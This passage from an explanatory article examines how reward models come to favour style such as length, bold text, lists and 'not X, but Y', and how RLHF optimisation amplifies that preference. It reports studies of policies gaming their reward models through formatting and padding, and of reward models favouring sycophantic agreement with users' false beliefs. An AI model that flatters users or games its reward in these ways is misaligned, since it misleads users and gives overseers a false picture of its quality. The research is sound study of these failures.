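Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, worked with individual neurons instead of autoencoder features. They measured five properties in 500 examples: length, the number of paragraphs, the share of words that an answer repeats from the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. For each property, they found the neurons whose activity rose or fell with it most closely. When scoring new answers, they held these neurons at their median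 values, so that their activity was the same for every answer.

The idea comes from causal analysis. An answer can affect its score through the selected neurons or through the rest of the network, and holding the neurons fixed leaves only the second route. The resulting change in the score is a causal effect of the neurons. But the researchers chose the neurons by correlation, and a neuron whose activity rises with length might also respond to how complete an answer is.

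The effects on RM-Bench were small. The table compares them with those of SteerRM and of an older method that estimates how the score rises with length and subtracts that increase.

| Reward model | Method | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Llama-based models (average) | None | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Six Llama-based models (average) | SteerRM | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| GRM (Gemma 2 2B) | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
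| GRM (Gemma 2 2B) | Neurons held fixed | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% |
| GRM (Gemma 2 2B) | Length effect subtracted | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX | Neurons held fixed | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |
| FsfairX | Length effect subtracted | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |

Holding neurons fixed helped GRM a little on hard pairs and slightly hurt FsfairX. The researchers fixed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and less than 0.1% in FsfairX, and they suspect this explains the difference. On RewardBench, overall accuracy rose by less than 0.2 points for both models. Accuracy fell by about a point or less on pairs in which the better answer had fewer paragraphs, which are among the pairs the method should have helped.

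In GRM, subtracting the effect of length shrank the gap between easy and hard pairs from 41 points to less than 3 and lowered performance on normal pairs by only about 1 point. In FsfairX, it reversed the gap, so that the reward model did better when the correct answer was the plainer one. Length and whatever goes along with it therefore account for most of the apparent preference for style in these two models. Subtracting the effect of length also removes any legitimate credit for completeness and, because Markdown answers are longer than plain ones, some of the effect of Markdown.

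Fein and colleagues found the direction in the activations that separates padded correct solutions from concise ones and removed only that component. In the older DeBERTa model, this cut the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on that benchmark across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same approach did not work for agreement with the user, because removing the agreement direction also removed some of the reward for agreeing with users who were right. The researchers think the preferences for particular models' styles are too entangled with content for such a simple correction.

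Researchers using SteerRM and the neuron method found most style signals in the early layers of the network. Sun, Yu and colleagues searched only the first ten layers because their autoencoders worked poorly beyond them, so their result alone is weak evidence for this pattern. Shinoda and colleagues searched every layer and mostly found the same pattern. It makes sense that a network detects bold text early, since this only requires noticing two asterisks, while judging whether a proof is valid requires combining information from the whole answer.

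### Do all reward models favour elaborate answers?

The preference for elaborate answers is common but not universal. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct was an exception in 2024, with higher accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs than on its easy ones. Its apparent resistance to style was partly a preference for plainer answers, which is a negative style weight. In the worked example, annotators would also produce a negative weight if they picked the styled answer in fewer than half of the unclear cases.

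*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) examines reward models that rate qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity separately and then combine the ratings. Some are designed to give verbosity a negative weight. On RM-Bench's easy pairs, where the correct answer is often longer, this penalty can outweigh that answer's higher ratings for substance and make the wrong answer win.

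In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) offer a different kind of counterevidence. Their benchmark has 2,830 pairs in which both answers are generally good, but only one addresses what a particular user cares about. They tested whether reward models could succeed through stylistic shortcuts. Simple classifiers given only the frequencies of words like "the" and "of", or only measures such as length and punctuation, identified the preferred answer at most 65% of the time. When another language model paraphrased all the answers, the average accuracy of six reward models changed by no more than 2.1 points.

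The paraphrasing result is good evidence that these reward models did not depend on exact wording. It is weaker evidence about length or formatting, because the researchers asked for changes in vocabulary and sentence structure, and a paraphrase of a long answer is usually long. The classifiers' 65% accuracy from style alone is also less reassuring than it looks, because the six reward models themselves were right in only 60% to 68% of pairs on average. The reward models could have got much of their accuracy from style, though this doesn't show that they did.

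### What else could produce a style weight?

These studies measure how much weight a reward model gives to style after training, but they do not record which training pairs annotators found hard to separate. They can therefore show that a model favours bold text or length, but not that it learned to do so from near-ties.

One rival explanation is that style often accompanies quality, so a reward model that detects substance poorly relies on style instead, as in the earlier calculation with the coin-tossing annotator. The Skywork-V2 results fit this explanation well. All the models in the series were trained with the same pipeline, so the near-ties in their data had the same kinds of labels. Accuracy on hard pairs ranged from 54.8% for the smallest model to 86.5% for the Llama-based one with 8 billion parameters. Differences in the models' ability to detect errors can explain that range more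 easily than the labels can.

Another possible source is synthetic data, in which AI models write the answers, judge them or do both. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found that the answers people preferred in Chatbot Arena data were 20% longer on average than the ones they rejected. In a dataset that GPT-4 had judged, the preferred answers were 36% longer. The comparison is loose because the answers in the two datasets came from different models, but it agrees with the finding by Saito and colleagues that GPT-4 favoured longer answers more than people did.

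Which model wrote each answer can matter even when no judge compares them. Liu, Yao and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for taking the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, because a reward model can then succeed by recognising the strong model's style. Training data built the same way would teach a reward model that shortcut, even though nobody had broken a tie. Fein and colleagues likewise suggest that reward models may have learned from synthetic data to prefer particular models' styles.

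However, synthetic data is only partly a rival explanation, because an AI judge can also break near-ties by style. Synthetic data is a separate cause only when the style signal has another source, such as how developers paired the answers.

The reward model may also have had the preference before it was trained on any comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports this for values, in a study that includes ten open reward models built on Llama and Gemma. A stylistic preference for formatted, well-edited text could plausibly be inherited in the same way from a language model trained on such text. Fein and colleagues also cite earlier work in which reward models ranked answers from their own family of language models slightly higher.

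Sun, Yu and colleagues took the ten formatting features they had found in the Skywork reward model and suppressed them in the five other Llama-based models. Accuracy on hard pairs rose in all five. They conclude that the bias comes from representations shared across the architecture rather than from each model's own training.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Because the autoencoders came from the base model, the experiment shows that reward models inherit the ability to detect Markdown, but not that they inherit a preference for it. The same detector could feed into a positive weight, a negative one or none. Suppressing the Skywork features also lowered one model's score on normal pairs by only 1.1 points but another's by 10.4, so the models used the same features in different ways. Two of the five models had started from Skywork reward models, which makes it harder to separate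 the effects of a shared architecture from those of shared training data.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. If ten such models all favour bold text, they may therefore be closer to one independent observation than to ten.

One result in *From Lists to Emojis* comes close to testing these explanations. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues trained a baseline reward model for experiments in which they deliberately added biased pairs. They trained the baseline only on pairs whose quality ratings differed by more than one point, and removed every example that contained bold text or lists. The training data therefore had few obvious near-ties and no direct evidence about either kind of formatting. The reward model was neutral about lists, at 51%, but favoured bold text in 57.5%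 of pairs. With 200 pairs, a result that far from 50% would be fairly unusual by chance, so the model may have inherited a small preference for bold text.

The other model's preference for bold text is much weaker than the 95.5% for FsfairX, so most of FsfairX's consistency probably came from its preference data. But the researchers removed the near-ties and the formatted pairs together, and the two models learned from different datasets, so the comparison cannot show whether the near-ties were responsible. Testing that would require training two reward models on the same answers and changing only the labels of the near-ties.

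## How does optimisation amplify a small preference for style?

A reward model with a mild preference for headings can produce a policy that uses headings in nearly every answer. Much of this growth follows from the goal that developers set, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the drift from the reference policy. The policy that does this best has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

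Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π*(y | x) is the probability after ideal training. Dividing by Z(x), the average of exp(r / β) over the reference policy's answers, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore reweights the answers that the reference policy could already write. The optimisation pressure is 1/β, so a weaker drift penalty means more pressure.

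### From five in eight to thirteen in fourteen

Suppose half of the reference policy's answers to a prompt are styled, and half are better in substance, independently of style. The reward model has the weights from the worked example, 0.512 for style and 0.432 for substance. At a pressure of 5, the formula multiplies the odds of a styled answer by exp(5 × 0.512) = 12.9, so 93% of the optimised policy's answers are styled. It multiplies the odds of a better answer by exp(5 × 0.432) = 8.7, so 90% are better in substance.

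| Pressure (1/β) | Styled answers | Better answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 60.6% |
| 2 | 73.6% | 70.3% |
| 5 | 92.8% | 89.7% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 98.7% |

At a pressure of 1, the policy copies the reward model's prediction about annotators, who would pick the styled answer in 62.5% of pairs with equal substance. A pressure of 5 raises those odds to the fifth power, so the policy gives the styled answer about 93% of the time.

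The policy has also improved a lot in substance. With the coin-tossing annotator's reward model, the same pressure would raise the share of better answers to 88% and leave the styled share at 50%, so in this example the preference for style does not reduce substance on average. The harm appears when style and substance conflict. Answers that are worse but styled now make up 9.6% of the total, and answers that are better but plain make up 6.4%, although the reference policy produced both equally often.

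Best-of-N can sacrifice more substance because it uses only the ranking of the scores. The reward model in the example ranks styled answers above plain ones, whatever their substance. With four candidates, the winner is styled unless all four are plain, so 94% of winners are styled, but only 74% are better in substance. Best-of-N uses substance only to choose between answers of the same style, which reverses the priorities of the annotator, who used style to break ties in substance. If the annotator had noticed half of the differences in substance, substance would have the larger weight and the two percentages would swap.

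### When the answers hardly differ in substance

Selection can act only on differences between answers that the policy writes. Suppose the question is easy, and 98% of the reference policy's answers are equally good and 2% are worse. A pressure of 5 raises the share of good answers only from 98% to 99.8%, but it raises the share of styled answers from 50% to 93%. About 97% of the gain in reward comes from style.

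Style also accounts for most of the gain when a question is too hard for the policy. If only 2% of the policy's answers are better than the rest, the same optimisation pressure raises that share to 15%, but about 80% of the gain still comes from style. Optimisation improves substance most on moderately hard questions, which the policy sometimes gets right.

The drift penalty does little to prevent this, because a policy can make a common habit universal without moving far from the reference policy. If half of the reference policy's answers are styled, a policy that writes only the styled ones has a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69, from the reference policy, however long the answers are. By comparison, policies in one experiment described below reached KL divergences of 112 to 261. For a style that appears in one answer out of 1,000, the divergence would be 6.9, so the penalty discourages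 unfamiliar styles more than familiar ones.

### Which behaviours grow?

Shapira and colleagues give the general condition in their work on sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. Let g be any measurable property of an answer. Under ideal training,

change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(r / β)) / Z

where the covariance is taken over the reference policy's answers to the prompt. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when it goes together with high values of exponentiated reward. For a property that an answer either has or lacks, the change is

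p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the reference policy's answers that have the property, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r / β) among answers with and without it. For style in the worked example, the effect of substance cancels and the formula gives 0.25 × (12.9 − 1) / 6.97 = 0.43, which is the rise from 50% to 93%. If all or none of the reference policy's answers have the property, p × (1 − p) is zero and optimisation does not change the share.

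The theorem is about covariance, and style can covary with reward even if the reward model gives it no weight. For example, the coin-tossing annotator's reward model rewards only substance. Suppose the reference policy's styled answers are better 80% of the time and its plain answers are better 20% of the time. At a pressure of 5, the styled share rises from 50% to 73%, only because good answers are more often styled. A rise in formatting after training is therefore weak evidence of a style bias. A cleaner test is to check whether formatting also rises among answers of equal substance, where this reward model would leave it unchanged.

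Weak optimisation pressure makes styled answers more common only if their average reward is higher than that of plain answers. Under strong pressure, the highest-scoring answers matter most, so the direction of change can reverse. Suppose every styled answer scores 1, while nine in ten plain answers score 0 and the tenth is excellent and scores 3. If half of the answers are styled at first, a pressure of 0.5 raises that share to 55%, but a pressure of 2 cuts it to 15%. More pressure can therefore reduce style if the reward model can recognise an excellent plain answer and the policy sometimes writes one.

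The result for best-of-N has the same form:

change in the average of g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

U is the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. As N grows, U^(N−1) becomes tiny for all but the top-ranked answers, so best-of-N amplifies the traits common among those answers.

Shapira and colleagues also connect the reward gap to annotators' choices. Their mixed-pair bias statistic covers pairs in which only one answer has the behaviour, and averages the log-odds that annotators choose that answer. In the worked example, the log-odds are 0.944 when the styled answer is better and 0.080 when it is worse, so the statistic is 0.512, which equals the style weight.

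This match is expected when some set of scores can reproduce the annotators' choice probabilities, because the statistic then equals the gap in average reward between the two kinds of answer. A positive statistic therefore guarantees that the behaviour grows under weak optimisation pressure. If no scores fit perfectly, the guarantee still holds when the statistic is large enough compared with the model's errors. For instance, if all the probabilities lie between 20% and 80% and the model is off by 2 percentage points on average, a statistic above 0.125 is enough.

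Styled answers can win most of the time and still have a lower average reward, because the statistic averages log-odds. Suppose the styled answer wins 55% of the time in 95 of 100 mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the other five, where it contains a glaring mistake. It wins 52% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are −0.04, so styled answers have a slightly lower average reward. Mistakes that annotators notice can therefore have a large effect on the average.

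### Does the gap predict what happens?

To test the prediction, Shapira and colleagues used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's earlier reply. One user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

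They then had a different language model answer the same prompts freely and applied best-of-N to its answers. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the others.

A reward gap measured on one model's answers predicted which way selection would shift another's, which is more informative than the expected result that a reward model selects the kind of answer it scores higher. The same should be true of style, since the theorem is not specific to agreement. But the experiment started with finished reward models, so it did not test the step from annotators' choices to the reward gap, which relies on the proof. Style may also be part of the measured gap, because the instruction to agree could have made answers warmer or more confident, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment.

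### Familiar wording sharpens the whole distribution

Typicality, the preference for familiar text that *Verbalized Sampling* estimated from HelpSteer ratings, is a special case because the reference policy itself supplies the measure of style. *Verbalized Sampling* writes the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α × log π_ref(y | x)

where r_true is the answer's true usefulness and α is the weight on typicality. Put this into the formula for the best policy. The typicality term becomes exp((α/β) × log π_ref), which is π_ref raised to the power α/β. Multiplying it by the π_ref already in the formula gives

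π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

Among equally useful answers, the last factor is the same for all, so training raises the reference policy's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them. With an exponent of 3, a 60/40 split between two equally good jokes becomes 0.6³ = 0.216 and 0.4³ = 0.064, or about 77/23 after rescaling. With a very large exponent, the policy would tell only the first joke.

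The exponent applies to individual answers, not to categories. If the 60% were spread evenly over six different jokes and the 40% belonged to a single joke, an exponent of 3 would raise the single joke's share to 91%. Under the formula, the model therefore repeats the most probable text more often, and a style becomes more common only if the most probable texts have it.

The size of the exponent in practice is much less clear. The HelpSteer estimates of α are for the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If the reward depends on the average, the exponent for an answer of L tokens is 1 + α/(β × L). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is about 1.29 for a joke of 20 tokens and 1.03 for an answer of 200. For ordinary answers, an exponent of 3 would take much more optimisation pressure, or a much stronger bias, than with these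 values.

### Planting a preference on purpose

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues trained a reward model to prefer formatting and measured the effect on the policy. They added pairs of answers to the unformatted data used to train their baseline reward model. The answers in each pair were identical except for one kind of formatting, and the formatted answer always won. In the worked example's terms, these pairs are true ties with a tie-break rate of 100%.

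| Share of biased pairs added | Reward model favours bold text | Reward model favours lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The 0.14% is about 100 pairs at most. So few were enough partly because the rest of the data contained no evidence about formatting to dilute their effect. Real preference data contain plenty of formatted answers that lost, and real annotators break ties less consistently. The experiment shows how readily a reward model learns from consistently broken ties, but its percentages would not carry over to an ordinary dataset.

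Best-of-N amplified the planted preference only moderately. With a reward model biased towards bold text and lists, increasing the number of candidates raised the share of answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. The rise in the worked example is far steeper. One likely reason for the difference is that formatting depends on the prompt. If a policy nearly always uses bold text for some questions and never for others, the candidates for any one question are formatted alike, so selecting among them does little to change how often bold text appears.

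Training the policy had a stronger effect. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues took a starting model that rarely used bold text and trained it in three ways with the reward model's scores. For offline DPO, the starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair. For iterative DPO, they split the same number of prompts into three rounds, and the latest policy wrote the answers in each round. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, also learns from the current policy's answers.

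| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

Offline DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 12, and iterative DPO by about 99. The first round of iterative DPO used a third of the prompts and produced about as much formatting as offline DPO did with all of them, so fresh answers seem to have mattered more than extra data.

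Iterative DPO tripled the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers with those of a reference model and corrects for length, but mathematics scores barely moved. This is mixed evidence that the policy mostly learned to look better. AlpacaEval's judge is a version of GPT-4, which favours bold text and lists, so the higher win rate could partly reflect style. But a mathematics test does not measure better explanations or more relevant advice, so the policy could also have improved in those ways.

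The researchers also did not run iterative DPO or PPO with a reward model trained without the planted pairs, so the table does not isolate the effect of those pairs. Another group's iterative DPO model, trained from the same starting point with a different reward model, used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, so deliberate planting was evidently not necessary for frequent bolding.

### Formatting over 600 steps of training

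Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tracked style throughout reinforcement learning. They trained small policies against small reward models and used the average score from two much stronger reward models as a proxy for true quality. In the first run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen reward model, the proxy score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, while the small reward model's score kept rising. The share of the small model's score gain that was not matched by the proxy rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600.

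To measure the effect of formatting, they removed it from the answers and scored the same words again. At step 100, formatting raised the answers' scores more with the stronger models than with the trained one. By step 600, it accounted for 35% of the growth in the gap between the two scores. Answers had also grown from 224 to 420 tokens.

A Llama reward model of equal accuracy had a different effect on the same Qwen policy. Formatting explained at most 4% of the gap, but answers grew to 847 tokens, and the policy began explaining how to look something up instead of answering. Best-of-N with up to 256 candidates did not produce the formatting effect, so the policies had learned something that selecting from the starting model's answers could not produce.

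These results fit the argument about amplification well, but they complicate the argument about near-ties. The stronger models supplied the preference labels, and Wang, Du and colleagues dropped pairs whose scores were almost equal. No annotator broke ties by style, yet the reward models still learned to give style too much weight. A better explanation is the other route to a style weight, in which the reward model recognises substance poorly and relies on style instead. This also explains why more data helped, whereas more data would not have removed a tie-breaking habit shared across the labels. With 64 candidates, the unsupported share of the gain fell from 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 pairs to 17% for those trained on 80,000.

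A follow-up comes closer to testing the near-tie route. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a control reward model and eight altered versions on the same 5,997 pairs of answers, changing only the labels. About 2,400 of the pairs compared an answer with a copy that lacked one feature, such as headers and bold text, list markers or a closing summary. They shifted the labels on these pairs towards or away from the feature, then continued training six policies for 200 steps with each version.

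Before training, they sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts and calculated how each feature covaried with the change in reward. They used this covariance to forecast how the feature would change, following the weak-pressure form of the theorem by Shapira and colleagues. For the six policies that stayed within the length limit, the forecasts agreed on the direction of 20 changes, and all 20 were correct. The forecasts also explained 82% of the variation in formatting and length.

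Labels on pairs with the same content can therefore change what a policy writes, even if the answers in the data stay the same. But the labels were artificial and the shifts were large. For headers and lists, the researchers moved the log-odds by 4, which raises a probability of 0.5 to about 0.98. The annotator in the worked example reaches only 0.619 on pairs with equal substance.

Covariance also predicted a side effect on length that the style weights alone would have missed. The researchers tried a second forecast, based on how much the reward fell when they deleted a feature. It predicted formatting overall about as well as covariance did, but explained only 7% of the changes in length, against 84% for covariance. When the reward for headers increased, the longer answers that contained them also scored higher, so length rose although nobody had changed the labels to favour it.

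### Why repeated rounds compound

Developers often repeat the process, using the trained policy as the next reference policy. If the reward model stays the same, the formula multiplies by exp(r / β) once per round, so five rounds at a pressure of 1 have the same effect as one round at a pressure of 5. Each round changes the styled share only a little, and the drift penalty never measures the total change because it is reset to the latest reference policy each round. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues updated the reference policy this way during iterative DPO.

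Generating new answers each round amplifies the effect further when a style is rare at the start. The starting model used bold text in 0.37% of its answers. With five answers per prompt, fewer than 2% of prompts would have an answer with bold text if such answers were spread evenly across prompts. After the first round, bold text is common enough for many pairs to differ in it, so the model has far more to learn from in the next round. Growth should be slow at first, fastest when about half of the answers have the style, and slow again near 100%.

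A feature that comes in degrees has no such ceiling. Even when every answer has bullet points, some have more than others, and the policy can drift towards numbers of bullet points that annotators never saw in the training pairs. The reward model may then be extrapolating from a preference for three bullet points to a preference for thirty.

New labels can correct this. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of training in which a larger reward model stood in for human labellers and judged the latest policy's answers. The trained reward models became harder to exploit with each round, especially when they were trained on the data from all earlier rounds. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early mistakes. Restarting from the original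 model was safer, but it limited how far the policy could improve.

The simulated labellers were right by definition, an assumption that near-ties undermine. Human annotators who see thirty bullet points may well start to prefer the plainer answer, and training on their new labels would then make the reward model favour style less. But new labels will not correct a mild taste that annotators share, because the annotators will apply it to the new pairs too. If the policy's remaining mistakes are also harder to see, the new labels will favour style even more strongly relative to substance.

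### What slows it down

Style shifts much less in real training than the ideal formula predicts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that after 200 steps, formatting and length had moved only about a quarter as far as the formula implies for their drift penalty. In longer runs, making the penalty four times weaker increased the eventual change in formatting by a factor of 1.9, compared with the 4 that the formula predicts, and had almost no effect on how fast the change began.

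Additional formatting can also raise the reward less when an answer already has a lot of it. Answers in that experiment contained about 16 headers or bold phrases and 15 list markers on average. Deleting only the headers and bold text lowered the reward by 0.17 standard deviations, and deleting only the list markers lowered it by 0.03, but deleting both lowered it by 0.49. The two kinds of formatting partly substitute for each other, so adding one helps less when an answer has plenty of the other.

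Developers can intervene directly, for instance by penalising length. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a chatbot, reports that answers had grown longer during earlier stages of training without becoming correspondingly more useful, so its developers reduced the reward for over-long answers during RLHF. But such a penalty can lower quality. When Wang, Du and colleagues added one, the final answers averaged 152 tokens, and AI judges preferred them to the starting model's answers 60% of the time, compared with 67% for the policy trained without a penalty.

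Suppressing one feature can also push the policy towards another. Two of the altered reward models in the follow-up experiment rewarded headers less and closing summaries more. After 200 steps, 48% and 30% of the answers from the policies trained with them reached the length limit, compared with 2–3% for the control.

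## Can the writing habits of deployed chatbots be traced to this mechanism?

No public case has all three kinds of evidence needed to trace a chatbot's habit to consistently broken near-ties: that the habit grew during preference training, that the reward model favoured it, and that the model did so because of how annotators labelled near-ties. Researchers in the amplification experiments knew what the reward model favoured and could watch the policy change, but users of a released chatbot see only its answers.

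### How much can released text show?

The best-known habit is the construction "not X, but Y". In *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious* (Oremus, 2026, The Atlantic), an OpenAI product manager acknowledged that ChatGPT uses it too often. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) counted the Mandarin version in answers from five commercial chatbots. It was 2.5 to 9.2 times as frequent as in human texts, although the human writers had answered different prompts and used it only 38 times in total.

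People also use the construction to correct real misunderstandings, so a high rate does not show that it is out of place. Peng and colleagues therefore had an AI model classify 307 of the chatbots' uses, and then checked its labels. About 53% of the uses were correct but unnecessary, because nothing in the context had suggested X or because the answer had already made the point. A third of 33 human uses were unnecessary. These judgements are difficult, and two human annotators agreed on only 77 of 100 cases.

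In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) studied a similar figure in English, epanorthosis, in which a speaker returns to what they have just said to strengthen, soften or retract it. In speeches, three sizes of Claude used forms such as "not X, but Y" 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 in human speeches. In informal answers to questions, the models used them 1.3 times, compared with 8.2 for people. Neither difference would remain significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres, and the human speeches were from the early twentieth century or before.

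If the underuse is real, a fixed bonus for the figure in every kind of text cannot explain these results. A reward model could have learned to favour it only in speeches, but the chatbots could also be copying an exaggerated idea of what a speech sounds like. Boggia thinks RLHF is probably the main cause, but says the measurements cannot test this because they include no base model.

Instructions can also change a habit without training. In Boggia's Italian tests, a one-line instruction cut the figure by between half and nearly three quarters. A difference between two chatbots may therefore come from their system prompts, the standing instructions that developers place before a user's message. The model behind a name can also change. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* that Xiaomi replaced a model in September 2026 without renaming it. They also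 found few comparable measurements of the newest models.

### Did "not X, but Y" grow during preference training?

Some developers publish copies of a model from several stages of training, so researchers can see when a habit grew. Peng and colleagues gave their Chinese prompts to 12 such copies from five model families. In all five, the construction was more frequent than in the base model after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Two families, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, also had copies trained with DPO. In Tülu 3, the rate rose by 0.02 per 10,000 characters during supervised training and by 0.15 during DPO. In OLMo 2, it rose by 0.08 and 0.12, but the change during supervised training became a decrease when the researchers left out answers that had been cut off.

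The rise during DPO fits the argument, but most of these models did not overuse the construction. Ten of the 12 copies used it less than 0.5 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, compared with 0.94 in the human texts and 2.4 to 8.7 for the commercial chatbots. These open models may lack whatever caused the much higher rates in commercial chatbots.

There is little sign in the preference data that annotators or AI judges rewarded the construction itself. In the Tülu 3 data, it appeared in 86 of about 272,000 chosen answers and 75 of the rejected ones. In the OLMo 2 data, the counts were 253 and 200 out of about 377,000. After Peng and colleagues adjusted for length and the share of Chinese text, the odds of being chosen were 0.95 times as high for answers with the construction as for those without it in one dataset, and 1.04 times as high in the other. Both estimates are compatible with no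 effect or a moderate one. Longer answers have more room for the construction, but length alone does not explain why the rate per character rose during DPO.

Finished reward models provide better evidence of a preference. Peng and colleagues compared each original answer with a version that said "Y, not X", and kept only the pairs in which an AI model had given both versions the same quality score. Excluding ties, FsfairX, OffsetBias and a Skywork model scored the original higher in 73% to 78% of these pairs. ArmoRM did so in 55%, which is close to neutral, and InternLM2 in only 36%. There were at most 67 pairs per model, and the test concerns the order of the two halves more than the habit of denying something first.

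The researchers also removed the denial and asked two AI judges to compare the versions. On a scale where 0.5 is a tie, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the original an average of 0.63 even when nothing in the context had suggested X, and GPT-6.1 Sol gave it 0.52. Neither judge favoured the construction more when it was needed. Claude called one sentence about Lionel Messi's World Cup title "slightly odd logically" but still preferred it because it "reads smoothly and passionately". If a developer used such a judge to label near-ties, the labels would lean towards the construction. But Peng and colleagues do not show that the developers of the five chatbots used these judges or reward models, so they do not trace the construction to near-ties in the chatbots' training data.

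### Do people choose overused words when little else differs?

Juzek and Ward (2025) tested human choices directly in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They first had the base and instruction-trained versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The trained version used "underscore" as a verb 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the base model, and "nuanced" 51 times, compared with less than one. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of those were also more frequent in its continuations than in the abstracts' real endings.

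This comparison shows that the overuse appeared after the base model was finished, but it does not show that preference training caused it, since the trained version had also been through supervised instruction tuning and other changes. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause because they know of no evidence that instruction tuning leads to overused words.

Juzek and Ward then had the trained Llama write many short abstracts from the same lists of keywords. They selected 30 pairs of similar length in which one abstract had many more of the words that had become more frequent. Many of these pairs were probably near-ties, although they did not measure whether one abstract was better in substance. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where companies often hire annotators, to choose between the abstracts. After they excluded careless participants,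 4,039 choices remained, and 52.4% favoured the abstract with more of the overused words.

Juzek and Ward report this result as highly significant, but their test treats every choice as independent, even though each person judged up to 20 pairs and there were only 30 pairs in all. Their regression, which allows for differences between people and between pairs, gives the same 52.4% with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors from an even split. The significance reported for the regression is for a comparison with zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. The experiment therefore suggests a small preference but does not establish one.

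Even if the preference is real, it is too weak to explain the overuse by itself. A win rate of 52.4% in true ties corresponds to a style weight of about 0.10. Under the formula for the ideal policy, that weight would multiply the odds of the wordier style by 2.6 at an optimisation pressure of 10, whereas the rate of "underscore" rose about 29-fold. The annotators who labelled Llama's training data may have preferred such words more strongly. Leaving out 21 of the most notorious words, including "realm", could also have weakened the effect in the experiment.

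The word "nuanced" is a particular problem for the explanation. It had the largest relative increase between the base and trained versions, yet when the abstract with more overused words contained "nuanced", people chose it in only 46.6% of comparisons, compared with 54.5% when it didn't. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after collecting the data. They suggest that the word may have caught readers' attention and put them off, as "delve" does. By 2025, people had seen a lot of AI writing, so their tastes may no longer have matched those of earlier annotators.

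Juzek and Ward also suggest that people who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. Style would then be deciding near-ties, but they did not test this explanation against others, such as age or dialect.

### Habits that human feedback is unlikely to explain

Some recent habits go against the preferences researchers have found in annotators. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, studied conversations, coding sessions and essays from nine recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, and five small open ones. They compared these with film subtitles, technical answers and student essays by people.

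All nine recent models used rare sequences of words more often than people did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in "this asymmetry bites". Most also used longer strings of nouns, put more words between grammatically linked parts of a sentence and, in conversation, more often dropped the "that" from clauses like "the house that the contractors built". Psycholinguists have linked such features to slower or harder reading.

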